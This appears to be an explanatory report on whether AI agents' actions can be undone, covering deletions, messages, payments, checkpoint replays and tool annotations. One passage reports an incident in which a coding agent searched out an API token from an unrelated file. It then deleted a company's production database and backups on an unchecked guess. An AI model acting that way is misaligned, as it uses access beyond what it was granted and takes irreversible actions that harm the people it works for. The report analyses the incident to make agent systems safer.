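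Cancelling a key's scheduled deletion takes only the key's ID, but it leaves the key disabled. A second call can enable it, which is right only if the key was enabled before. A caller can also schedule the deletion of a disabled key, and neither the arguments nor the response shows which state it was in. An undo script that always enables the key might therefore reactivate one that someone had disabled on purpose.

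### One deletion, two outcomes at Railway

Railway, which hosts programs and databases for developers, offered a retention window for a deletion in one interface but not in another. In March 2025, Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025) announced a hold window for deleted projects. Deleting a volume, a virtual disk on which customers keep their databases, was final until August, when *Image Upgrades, Passkeys, Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) announced a 48-hour window.

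Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* includes simplified code for delayed volume deletion. When a customer deletes a volume in Railway's web dashboard, the program writes a deletion time 48 hours ahead into the volume's record, emails the administrators and waits for a cancellation. If one arrives, the program clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise, it runs a recursive command that destroys the volume and everything stored under it.

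The same code deletes a volume immediately if the caller hasn't requested a delay, or if the request lacks a user or the ID of a set of dashboard changes. A request sent straight to the API would probably lack that ID, which may be why the deletion wasn't delayed, though Abdelwahab doesn't make that connection. It would have been safer to refuse or delay the deletion when information was missing.

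On 13 April 2026, a Railway customer lost a production database by giving the API call volumeDelete the wrong volume ID. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, explains that two volumes were attached at the same location, which stopped the database from starting, and that the customer had meant to delete the spare one. A Railway employee replied that the call deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to the dashboard. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* did warn that the call would permanently delete the volume and its data.

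Eleven days later, an AI agent made the same call and deleted a volume belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April, and PocketOS's founder published a long account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

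According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, so it searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent then sent a request containing the token, the operation name volumeDelete and a volume ID, which deleted the production database in nine seconds.

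When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its mistake. Still, the command was easy to misread because it identified the volume only by an ID such as 3d2c42fb, which didn't show that the volume held production data.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Crane blamed Railway for storing them on the same volume, and cited a line in its documentation saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest backup he could use was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent that Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to pick up cars. Businesses that had signed up after that backup were missing from the restored database, but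 the payment system kept billing them.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) reported that the three months of records were permanently lost. But on 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. By then PocketOS's customers had been working with the older copy for about two days, so someone presumably had to combine their new entries with the recovered data.

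In Railway's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirmed that the API had deleted volumes immediately, while the dashboard had a 48-hour window for the same action. He disputed Crane's claim that every token gave full access, saying that narrower ones existed, but admitted that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

Railway then changed volumeDelete. According to its *Changelog #0288*, the call now hides the volume for 48 hours, as the dashboard does, and Abdelwahab added that Railway also delays the deletion of the backups. The command is the same as before, so identical log entries can record a permanent deletion on 24 April and, in mid-May, a deletion that the customer had two days to reverse.

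### What a customer can undo and what a provider can recover

PocketOS got its data back, but it could not have restored the data itself through Railway's API, so the deletion was a hard delete under the definitions used here. Whether a provider can recover data after a hard delete depends on what copies it happens to have, whether its systems have reused the disk space, and how much time its staff will put in. The customer controls none of these and cannot check them beforehand.

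Abdelwahab says Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, including those who haven't set up their own backups. He doesn't say whether the PocketOS data came from these or from storage that Railway hadn't yet erased. He also says the volume's ordinary backups only looked unavailable in the dashboard, which doesn't fit easily with Crane's account or Railway's documentation. None of these accounts explains why antjanlaban, who had asked for "even a block-level snapshot" eleven days earlier, got a reply that didn't mention disaster backups.

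A later case suggests that customers still can't count on them. whoszsubham (2026), in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, reported deleting a live project on 18 June with Railway's command-line tool while clearing out empty duplicates. The reply on the forum was that deletions through the command line or API were immediate and permanent, and that the customer had no backups configured. The data could be recovered only if the storage system hadn't yet erased the volume, which Railway's storage team was checking. The thread closed two days later without a public answer.

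That reply came after Railway had introduced the window for volumes in the API, so either the change didn't cover volumes deleted along with their project or the reply was out of date. The command-line tool is also unclear, because version 5.7.0 warns that deleting a project "cannot be undone" and then calls an operation named ProjectScheduleDelete, which sounds like a delayed deletion. The command's documentation also describes the deletion as permanent (Railway). An operator should treat it as permanent until a test on an unimportant project shows otherwise.

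Wiping a volume, which empties it without deleting it, has no recovery window. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported replacing a production volume in May and was told that a deleted volume could be restored for 48 hours from an emailed link, but that there was "no path forward" for a wiped one. Wiping also deletes the volume's backups, which Railway's *Backups* lists as a known limitation. Railway's PostgreSQL guide says that backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume, and recommends exporting the database to protect against that (Railway). An export stored with another provider would survive either operation.

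Some services let an organization's administrator restore data that the user no longer can. In Google Workspace, the business version of Gmail and Drive, an administrator can restore a user's mail and files for 25 days after they leave the trash. An agent that works with a user's account can't undo emptying the trash, even during those 25 days.

### Side effects of keeping deleted objects

A successful soft deletion can look like a failure because the object still exists. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon tried to delete a leftover Railway volume. The command-line tool reported success and the API returned "true", but the volume was still listed. meirelon reported a bug after five attempts, which included deleting the volume from a new service and then deleting that service. Railway replied that the deletion had worked and that the volume was in its 48-hour window. meirelon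 agreed and suggested that the tool say "queued for deletion" and mention the 48 hours. *Detached volume cannot be deleted* describes six attempts by another customer with the same symptom.

An agent that checks its work by listing the volumes could easily fall into the same loop. At Railway, the repeated attempts seem to have only wasted effort. On S3, each repeated deletion by name adds another delete marker. After five deletions, someone has to remove all five markers before the file reappears, so an undo that removes only the newest one appears to fail.

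Deleted objects can also use up a customer's allowance. ddsna reached a limit of 10 volumes that included deleted ones, and found a button to restore them but none to purge them. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on Railway's free plan deleted a service and couldn't install a new copy because the old volume still counted towards the plan's resources. Railway replied that customers can't force the deletion during the 48-hour grace period. In *Orphaned bucket still counting toward quota* (2026), Railway told a customer who had used all 3 permitted storage buckets that even its staff couldn't release a deleted one early.

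This makes "delete the old one and create a new one" a risky plan for an agent, because the deletion takes the old service offline and the creation may then fail for two days. The creation can also fail because the deleted resource still has the name. In *Cannot restore my volume*, injung accidentally deleted a volume and couldn't create another with the same name. The restore link in the email did nothing, but injung eventually restored the volume from the dashboard's activity feed.

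Soft deletion is of little use to a customer who doesn't know how to restore the data. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), an anonymous Railway customer who had deleted a development database by mistake found its volume still listed, marked "Ready" with a scheduled deletion date. The customer attached it to a service, and the command-line tool reported success, but every attempt to read the files failed. After the data was gone, Railway explained that a volume in this state is frozen and that the customer should have used the restore link emailed to the workspace's administrators.

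An agent working from the command line would have the same difficulty, because Railway's volume command has no restore option (Railway). The agent can delete a volume by itself, but a person has to restore it from the email or the dashboard within 48 hours. The command-line tool does not let AI agents delete individual files from a volume.

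## What can be done after a message is sent or a payment is made?

Soft deletion and versioning work because the old data is still in the service's own storage. A sent message changes things that the sender's service doesn't store. Suppose an agent emails a supplier an order for 400 chairs instead of 40. Restoring a before-image of the company's mail system would remove the email from the Sent folder, but the supplier would still have its own copy, and perhaps another that a clerk forwarded to the warehouse. The clerk would still know about the order, and the factory may have started cutting wood.

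A before-image of the supplier's computers wouldn't solve this either. Restoring it would erase the supplier's other work since then, and wouldn't change the clerk's memory or the cut wood. The company can compensate by sending a second email that corrects the order, and perhaps by paying for the wood.

### Gray's "real" actions

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts the actions in a transaction into three kinds. The system doesn't need to undo an unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file. It can and must undo a protected action, such as an ordinary database update, if the transaction fails. It can't undo a real action, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing, even if it has kept a log.

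Gray's solution was to postpone real actions. While the transaction runs, the system only writes "dispense $100" in a log. It carries out the action after the transaction commits and can no longer be cancelled. Each logged action also has a name, such as a sequence number. If the system crashes and works through the log again, it can recognise "dispense $100, number 57" as a duplicate and discard it.

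Gray classed ordinary message operations as protected actions, which can be undone, rather than real actions, which cannot. That makes sense for messages between programs in one transaction system, because the system can hide them from other transactions until the commit. An email to another company is more like cash from a dispenser, because the sender's system can't take it back.

In Gray's account, once a transaction commits, only further transactions can change its effects. If a company underpays someone, for example, it runs another transaction to pay the difference. Gray called this a compensating transaction. Accountants likewise mark an error in the books and add a new entry that offsets it, rather than altering the original.

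### Sagas

Gray used a travel agent to show why one transaction can't cover a trip that involves several companies. The agent books a flight, a car and a hotel room, and each booking is final as soon as the company accepts it. If the customer cancels the trip, the agent has to cancel each booking separately. Gray proposed that the response to each booking should include the name and parameters of the transaction that compensates for it, and that the agent's system should log them. He suggested that the compensating transaction could send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this" if all else fails.

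Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this idea into a general model in 1987 and called it a saga. *ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992) describes a saga as a set of relatively independent transactions, each of which can commit before the saga does. If the saga later aborts, the system runs a compensating transaction for each transaction that has committed. For example, if the flight and hotel bookings succeed but no car is available, the system cancels the hotel and the flight.

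Cancellations usually run in the reverse order of the original steps. Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Compensating Action* requires this when the steps acted on the same resource. Microsoft's current guidance for cloud developers, *Compensating Transaction pattern*, allows other orders and lets some cancellations run in parallel. It also notes that a failed step doesn't always require cancelling the earlier ones. For example, if the first hotel is full, a customer who has already booked flights would probably prefer another hotel to losing the flights.

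### How compensation differs from an inverse

A saga's steps are visible to other people before the saga finishes, and they may act on what they see. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give an example with a flight of 100 seats. The airline has already reserved 95 of them and rejected 10 requests:

| Event | Seats reserved | Requests rejected |
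|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 10 |
| The agent books 5 seats | 100 | 10 |
| Another customer asks for 3 seats | 100 | 11 |
| The agent cancels its 5 seats | 95 | 11 |
| If the agent had never booked | 98 | 10 |

The cancellation subtracts exactly what the booking added, so the number of reserved seats returns to 95. But without the agent's mistake, the other customer would have got 3 seats. If the flight had started with only 90 seats reserved, the other customer would have got those 3 seats with or without the mistake, and the flight would have ended with 93 reserved.

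Korth and colleagues call a compensation sound if the final state is the same as if the mistaken transaction had never run and only the transactions that depended on it had. The compensation in the 95-seat example isn't sound, though they consider the result acceptable. They also require compensation to amount to an ordinary undo if no other transaction has read what the mistaken one wrote. Messages are a hard case by this standard because people send them for others to read.

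The right compensation often depends on policy, which the original command doesn't contain. Suppose the command was "sell item 81 to customer 12" and the customer returns the item. The shop may give a refund or store credit. The sale may also have prompted an order to the supplier and added the customer to a mailing list, and someone has to decide whether to reverse those too.

Compensation can also fail or cost money. According to Enterprise Integration Patterns, a bank may be unable to take back a mistaken credit because the account holder has withdrawn the money. Airlines typically charge for cancellations. Even a successful reversal leaves two transfers on the bank statement. Because compensation can fail, Microsoft advises developers to record its progress and make each step safe to repeat. It also recommends alerting a person when automatic recovery fails.

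### Three things that go by the name "undo"

Messaging services use words like "undo", "unsend" and "delete" for three different operations. One holds a message before sending it, a second deletes a stored copy, and a third sends the recipient's system a request to remove its copy.

Gmail's "Undo" button belongs to the first kind. The sender can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. Ask Leo's *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* explains that Gmail waits that long before it sends the message. A message cancelled in time therefore never reaches the recipient. After that period, the sender cannot recall the email, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

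An agent usually doesn't get those seconds. The send call in Gmail's API has no setting for a delay, so a developer who wants one has to build it into the agent's tool.

Whether deleting a message removes it for the recipient depends on who stores it. Each person in an email exchange has a separate copy, so moving a message from the Sent folder to the trash doesn't affect the recipient's copy. In Slack, a workplace chat service, everyone in a channel reads the same stored message, so deleting it removes it for all of them. Slack's delete call takes the channel and the message's timestamp, which Slack returns when the agent posts the message, so a log without responses doesn't contain enough information to make the call. Deleting the message doesn't remove a notification that has already shown the text on someone's phone, and the workspace's owner can choose to retain deleted messages.

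Deleting the record of a text message can make matters worse. Twilio, a company that sends texts for other businesses, lets an API caller delete a message's record by its identifier, but the text stays on the recipient's phone. If an agent texts a customer the wrong price and then deletes the record to undo the mistake, the customer still has the wrong price and the business has lost its record of what the agent wrote.

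WhatsApp's "delete for everyone" sends the recipients' apps a request to remove the message and replace it with a deletion notice. The sender can use it for about two days after sending the message. WhatsApp warns that recipients may see the message before it is deleted and the sender is not notified if the deletion fails.

### Recall in Outlook

The most developed recall system for email is in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organizations. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, when someone recalls a message from Outlook, the service tries to delete the original from the recipients' mailboxes. It can find the message in any folder and delete it even if the recipient has read it, unless an administrator has turned off recall of read messages. The sender then gets a report of which recalls succeeded. Microsoft introduced these features in 2023.

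Exchange Online's default settings allow recalls for 365 days and don't alert recipients, according to Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the "New" Message Recall*. The service originally deleted all recalled messages silently, but Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) added optional notices. If an agent mistakenly emails an employee that their job ends on Friday and the employee reads it, a silent recall deletes the email and, with it, the employee's evidence that it was sent. Sending a correction would be kinder, whether or not the email is also recalled.

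Until this year, senders could recall messages only within their own organization, for what Microsoft called privacy and legal reasons. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Cross-tenant Message Recall* (2026) announced recalls between organizations, and AdminDroid, which sells tools for Microsoft administrators, reported that the rollout would begin in mid-August. The feature is off by default. It works only if the recipient's organization has added the sender's organization to its list of those allowed to recall messages, according to Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online*.

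Suppose an agent emails a confidential price list to six colleagues and four customers. A recall can remove at most the colleagues' six copies unless the customers' organizations have opted in to recalls. If one colleague has already forwarded the list to a customer on another mail service, the recall can't remove that copy.

| Service | Can the sender hold the message? | What does deletion remove? | Can the sender recall it? |
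|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Up to 30 seconds on the website | The sender's copy | No |
| Outlook with Exchange Online | Up to 10 seconds on the website | The sender's copy | Within the organization, or from others that allow it |
| Slack | If the sender schedules it | The shared copy | Deletion does this |
| WhatsApp | No | The sender's copy, with "delete for me" | Yes, for about two days |
| Text message through Twilio | If the sender schedules it | Twilio's record | No |

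### Updates that send messages

An agent can send a message without calling anything named "send". In Jira, a task tracker, the call that edits a task has an optional setting, notifyUsers, that is on by default. Changing a due date can therefore email everyone who watches the task. The logged command contains the task number and the new date, so it looks like an ordinary overwrite.

Undoing an update that sends notification emails may send another round of them. If an agent moves the due dates of 300 tasks with four watchers each, it may trigger 1,200 emails, and restoring the dates from a before-image may trigger another 1,200. Turning the notifications off requires administrator rights, and turning them off only for the undo would leave the watchers believing the wrong dates.

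Google Calendar's API has a similar setting for invitations and cancellations. By default it doesn't notify guests, though Google warns that some emails may still go out. Google also warns that turning notifications off can leave events out of sync on other people's calendars. If an agent deletes a meeting without notifying the guests, some of them may still turn up.

Updates can also trigger other programs through webhooks, which are requests that a service sends to another program when something changes. A shop might use one to notify its warehouse when an order's status becomes "paid". If an agent marks the wrong order as paid, the warehouse's program may buy a shipping label and put the parcel in the queue. Setting the status back to "unpaid" restores the database exactly, but the parcel still ships unless someone has built a webhook for that change.

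The arguments don't show whether a webhook exists, since an administrator sets it up separately and can change it at any time. An agent with enough access could list the webhooks before it makes a change. But the list shows only where the requests go, and the programs that receive them may send further requests.

### A card payment, step by step

A card payment has a stage at which the merchant can still cancel it. These are the steps at Stripe, a large payment processor, for a merchant that authorises a payment before taking the money:

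| Step | What happens | Identifier the call needs | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The customer's bank approves $100 and sets it aside | None, but Stripe returns a payment ID | Cancel or capture |
| Cancellation before capture | The bank releases the $100 | Payment ID | A new payment |
| Capture | The merchant takes the $100 | Payment ID | Refund |
| Refund | The merchant sends back all or part of it | Payment ID | A new payment, if the customer agrees |
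| Dispute | The customer's bank takes the money back | None, since the customer starts it with the bank | The merchant can contest it using the dispute's ID |

The authorisation call includes the amount, the currency and the customer's card. Stripe generates the payment ID and returns it in the response. An agent that logs only the call's arguments would have to search for the payment before it could cancel, capture or refund it, as with a new EC2 machine.

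Cancelling a payment before capture is close to a true inverse. No money has moved, and the bank releases the hold on the customer's account, though this may take a few days and the customer can't spend the $100 until then. An authorisation for an online payment usually lapses after about seven days if the merchant doesn't capture it.

Many payments skip this stage because Stripe captures a payment as soon as the bank approves it, unless the caller asks for manual capture. One optional parameter therefore determines whether the merchant can cancel the payment or has to refund it.

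### Who pays for a refund?

Stripe's standard US price for an online payment with a domestic card is 2.9% plus 30 cents. On a $100 charge, that is $2.90 + $0.30 = $3.20. Stripe doesn't charge for a refund, but it doesn't return the original fee either:

| Event | Customer | Merchant | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of $100 | −$100.00 | +$96.80 | +$3.20 |
| Full refund | +$100.00 | −$100.00 | $0.00 |
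| Total | $0.00 | −$3.20 | +$3.20 |

The merchant loses Stripe's $3.20 fee. If it had cancelled the payment before capture, it would have lost nothing on this price plan, because Stripe charges the fee only at capture.

If an agent mistakenly charges 500 customers $20 each, and the fee on each charge is $0.88, refunding everyone costs the merchant $440 in fees. The refunds take about 5 to 10 business days to reach the customers. If a customer's rent payment bounces in the meantime, the refund doesn't cover that loss.

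A refund can also fail, for example if the customer has closed the account. Stripe then returns the money to the merchant, who has to find another way to pay the customer. If the agent refunded the wrong person, the merchant generally can't reverse the refund and has to ask for a new payment.

If the merchant does nothing, the customer can dispute the charge with the bank, often for up to 120 days. Stripe then takes the $100 back from the merchant and charges a $15 dispute fee in the US. A merchant that accepts the dispute loses $18.20 in fees, including the original $3.20, plus the value of any goods it has sent. Refunding a mistaken charge quickly is much cheaper than waiting for the customer to notice.

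### Bank transfers and blockchains

Customers can dispute card payments because the card networks' rules let the customer's bank take money back without the merchant's consent. But in the US, the rules of the RTP network and of FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, make a completed instant bank transfer final. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the receiving bank doesn't have to return it.

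Under the European rules for instant transfers in euros, a bank that has sent a transfer twice has 10 business days to request a recall of the duplicate. The receiving bank can refuse, for instance because the account is empty or the recipient objects. Recalling a transfer, like recalling an email, depends on someone else's system and often on their consent.

No bank can reverse a Bitcoin payment. Only the recipient can refund it, according to Bitcoin.org, an information site for users. While a transaction is waiting to enter the blockchain, the sender can often replace it with one that pays a higher fee and returns the coins to the sender. A new block appears about every 10 minutes on average, so an agent that notices its mistake an hour later is almost certainly too late to do this.

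| Payment | Before completion | Afterwards | Can anyone force a return under the system's rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The merchant can cancel until capture | The merchant can refund it | Yes, the customer's bank through a dispute |
| RTP or FedNow | Usually no time to cancel | The recipient's bank can return it on request | No |
| Instant euro transfer | Usually no time to cancel | The recipient's bank can return it after a recall | No |
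| Bitcoin | The sender can often replace it | The recipient can send the coins back | No |

Fraud laws may give some victims a right to their money back, but usually a bank compensates them rather than reversing the payment, and these laws don't cover every case where an agent mistypes an account number.

Compensation also requires a way to reach the other party. A merchant can refund a card payment without knowing the card number, because the payment ID is enough. After a mistaken Bitcoin payment, the sender may know only the recipient's address, a string of characters, and have no way to contact its owner. If the agent mistyped the address and the software still accepted it, the address may have no owner.

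### Why restoring an agent can make it pay twice

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's own state, so they can recover from a crash or go back and try something else. A checkpoint doesn't include the payment processor's records or the recipient's bank account, so restoring one erases the agent's memory of a payment without reversing the payment. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a service may also treat a request the agent regenerates after a restore as new, so the payment may repeat.

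How often a framework repeats finished work when it resumes depends on the framework and on why the work stopped. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) ran the same kinds of test on five frameworks, using scripted steps instead of a language model for the main comparison. LangGraph didn't repeat recorded work after a planned pause, but did repeat it after the operating system killed the process. According to CrewAI's documentation, the framework resumes without running completed work again, but the version Khan tested ran it again. LlamaIndex tells developers who use its Workflows framework to make earlier work safe to repeat. A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another could therefore introduce duplicate payments without changing the payment step.

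Human approval doesn't necessarily prevent this. Khan also had several processes resume one paused run at the same moment, after a single approval. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action. If that action were a payment, five processes would make five payments. A fix that marks the approval as used, in a shared database and before any work starts, let one process continue and stopped the others.

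These results apply to particular versions and come from one independent researcher, who is keeping the code private until publication. Khan doesn't estimate how often duplicates occur in practice.

An idempotency key lets a processor recognise a repeated payment request, but only if the agent sends the same key. Here the agent chooses a new key each time it pays an invoice:

| Event | In the agent's state | At the processor |
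|---|---|---|
| The system saves a checkpoint | Invoice 4471 unpaid | No payment |
| The agent creates key A and pays | Invoice 4471 paid with key A | $100 |
| The agent crashes and the system restores the checkpoint | Invoice 4471 unpaid | $100 |
| The agent creates key B and pays | Invoice 4471 paid with key B | $200 |

The processor worked correctly in this example. It received two requests with different keys, just as it would if someone meant to pay twice.

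The key must stay the same after the restore, so the tool can either save it outside the checkpoint before paying or derive it from something the restore doesn't change, such as the invoice number ("pay-invoice-4471"). The second request then has the same key as the first, and the processor returns the first result instead of charging again. A key based only on the invoice number would also block a legitimate second instalment, so the tool should add the instalment number.

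A key that survives the restore does not always prevent a second payment. Stripe compares the new request with the original and returns an error if the parameters differ. This prevents a duplicate if the restored agent rounds the amount differently, but an agent that misunderstands the error and retries with a new key will pay twice. Stripe may also remove keys once they are 24 hours old, so an agent restored on Monday to Friday's checkpoint could send exactly the same request with the same key and pay again. To avoid this, the agent would have to search the processor's records for a payment with that invoice number before paying.

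Refunds have the same problem in a milder form. Stripe doesn't let a merchant refund more than the original payment, so repeating a full refund fails. But if the agent meant to refund $30 of a $100 payment, a repeat succeeds and the customer gets $60.

### Drafts and pending items

Most of the work in a send or a payment can be undone if it is split into two calls, one that prepares the item and one that releases it. In Gmail, an agent can create a draft and get its ID in the response. Until someone sends the draft, deleting it by that ID completely undoes its creation, because nobody outside the account has seen it. This is Gray's postponement of real actions, with a person or a later check in place of the commit.

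| Item | Staged form | How to cancel it | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Gmail draft | Delete the draft | It stays unsent |
| Slack message | Scheduled message | Delete it before its time | Slack posts it |
| Text message | Scheduled message at Twilio | Cancel it before its time | Twilio sends it |
| Card payment | Authorisation without capture | Cancel the payment | The hold lapses |

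Cancelling any of the four requires an identifier from the response. If nobody reviews the message, a draft stays unsent but a scheduled message still goes out, so scheduling protects only against mistakes that someone notices in time.

Sending a reviewed draft still cannot be undone, only compensated for at best. Its log entry may also be less informative than that of a direct send, because the command "send draft r-8812" contains neither the text nor the recipient. If the draft in Gmail changes after the reviewer reads it, the agent will send a message that the reviewer did not approve. The tool should save the exact content at approval and refuse to send anything else.

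Staging also does little if the agent can release its own drafts. Google's permission for creating drafts in Gmail also allows sending them, so an organization that wants a person to approve each email has to enforce that approval in the agent's tool. For card payments, the merchant could give the agent a tool that only authorizes payments and leave capture to its staff.

A staged item can affect other people before it is released. An uncaptured authorisation reduces what the customer can spend, and an unpaid hold on an airline seat may turn another passenger away, as in the example with 100 seats. A draft email has no such effect. Some operations, such as instant transfers, cannot be staged at the service. The company can instead keep the instruction in its own queue and call the bank only after approval.

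When a job has several steps, their order matters too. Microsoft advises developers to put irreversible steps after all the critical checks, and Enterprise Integration Patterns recommends leaving the hardest action to reverse until last. An agent planning a trip should book the hotel with free cancellation first and the non-refundable flight second. If no flight is available, it can cancel the hotel at no charge. If it booked the flight first and then found the hotel full, the customer would have a non-refundable ticket and nowhere to stay.

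## How do agent systems judge which tool calls can be undone, and how well?

An agent can leave the hardest step until last only if it, or the software that supervises it, knows which steps are hard to undo. A tool's name rarely settles this. Many agents have a general tool that passes any SQL statement to a database, and its calls can fall into all four categories:

| Statement sent to the tool | What an undo requires |
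|---|---|
| `UPDATE products SET stock = stock + 5 WHERE id = 81` | The arguments |
| `INSERT INTO orders (product) VALUES (81) RETURNING id` | The id in the response |
| `UPDATE products SET stock = 20 WHERE id = 81` | A saved copy of the old figure |
| `INSERT INTO outbox (recipient, body) VALUES (...)`, where another program emails every new row | At best, a correction email |

The last statement looks like any other insertion. Deleting the row undoes it completely if no program reads the outbox table, but neither the tool's name nor the statement shows whether any program does.

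Sorting statements by their first word doesn't work either, because a statement that begins with SELECT normally only reads data but can call functions that change it. In PostgreSQL, `SELECT setval('order_numbers', 1)` resets the counter that numbers new orders, and the response gives only the new value. Shell commands are even harder to judge. A command such as `python cleanup.py` contains only the name of a script, so someone reading the log would need the script as it was when the agent ran it.

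The same call can also change category with the settings around it, as deletions did at S3 and Railway. *Can You Undo It?* measured this effect for closing a browser tab that contains unsaved writing. The test pages held either a plain text box or an editor with formatting, and some of them saved the draft in the browser's local storage. After closing the tab, the experimenters either used the browser's command for reopening closed tabs or loaded the address afresh:

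| What the page saves | Reopened in Chromium or Firefox | Reopened in Safari | Loaded afresh in any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing | Full draft | Nothing | Nothing |
| Plain text box, every change | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Plain text box, first edit only | Full draft | First edit | First edit |
| Formatted editor, nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

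The agent's call is the same in every row. Each result comes from two short drafts and one repeat. The browsers also ran with different settings and automation methods, so the differences in results may not be due to the browsers themselves.

### What the Model Context Protocol's hints cover

The Model Context Protocol lets developers describe a tool with four true-or-false hints. The hints are for the client, the program that runs the agent and can ask the user for approval before a call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model chooses which tool to call.

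| Hint | What "true" means | Value if the developer gives none |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False |
| Destructive | It may do more than add things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | It deals with outside parties or systems | True |

A client that follows the defaults treats a tool with no hints as one that may destroy data and reach outsiders. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project wrote in a March review of the hints that many servers supply none, and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

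None of the hints identifies an inverse. For example, "set the stock to 20" and "change the stock from 12 to 20" have the same four hints, because both overwrite a value, are safe to repeat and stay inside one database. Only the second can be undone from its arguments, because they include the old value and the service rejects the call unless the stock is 12. A tool that posts to a public channel only adds a message, so its developer can fairly mark it as non-destructive, even though deleting the post would not undo people having read it.

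The idempotent hint may mislead someone looking for operations that can be undone, because calls that are safe to retry often can't be undone from their arguments.

A hint also describes a whole tool rather than a single call. The general SQL tool has one set of hints for every statement, so a careful developer has to choose hints that fit the most destructive statement it can run.

A malicious or careless server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, so Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* says clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from an untrusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, questioned during the original review how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every field a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

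The current Model Context Protocol specification dates from 28 July 2026. Its main change, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), is that the protocol no longer keeps a session between calls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that a server that needs to connect several calls now creates a handle, a kind of reference number, which the caller passes as an ordinary argument. Suppose a shop's server used to find the customer's basket from the session, so the logged call "add product 81" didn't identify the basket. The call is now logged as "add product 81 to basket x7", and a reader of the log knows which basket to remove the product from. To undo the call that created the basket, the reader still needs its response, because the server chose "x7".

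A working group on the hints, whose charter lists these four as the existing set, is considering further changes. Model Context Protocol counts six proposals there, and the group is also considering hints that the server attaches to a response or computes when the call runs. Either could describe the actual call instead of everything the tool might do. Developers can already use a tool's custom data field to store the name of an undo call. But ordinary clients won't look for a field they aren't built to read, so this works mainly where one organization runs both the server and the client.

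### A registry of 536 tools

Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi, who wrote *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated November 2026, propose five classes that a client could use instead. They also published a registry that assigns one to each of 536 tools on 20 servers:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The call changes nothing | Go ahead |
| R1 | The caller can restore the earlier state exactly | Go ahead, then tell the user |
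| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

R1 requires that someone has recorded the earlier state in full, that the caller can write it back without help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. It therefore covers "set the stock to 20" as long as the old figure is on file. As with the definition in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, the label doesn't help someone who has only a command log.

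The registry gives each tool the class of its broadest effect, then lowers that class for narrowly defined calls, such as a file-editing call that only previews the edit. A lowering rule must recognise a specific harmless form of the call, not just the absence of an alarming word. Unknown tools get R4.

An operator can also change a class to suit a deployment, with a written reason. To lower an edit of a private file to R1, the operator must specify what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The software must confirm that the copy exists before the edit runs. When the experimenters made the copy unavailable, the edit reverted to R4 and didn't run. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a message to outsiders.

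Waghmare and Sufi compared the registry with the protocol's hints. They assigned R0 to tools hinted as read-only and R4 to any other open-world tool. For the remaining tools, they assigned R3 if the hint was destructive and R1 if it was non-destructive. They found usable hints for 481 tools, and the hints gave a different class from the registry for 118 of them. Sufi separately reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them.

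| Registry class | Tools | Hints give the same class | Reviewer gave the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 280 of 303 | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 7 of 28 | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 0 of 13 | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 3 of 39 | 11 of 33 |
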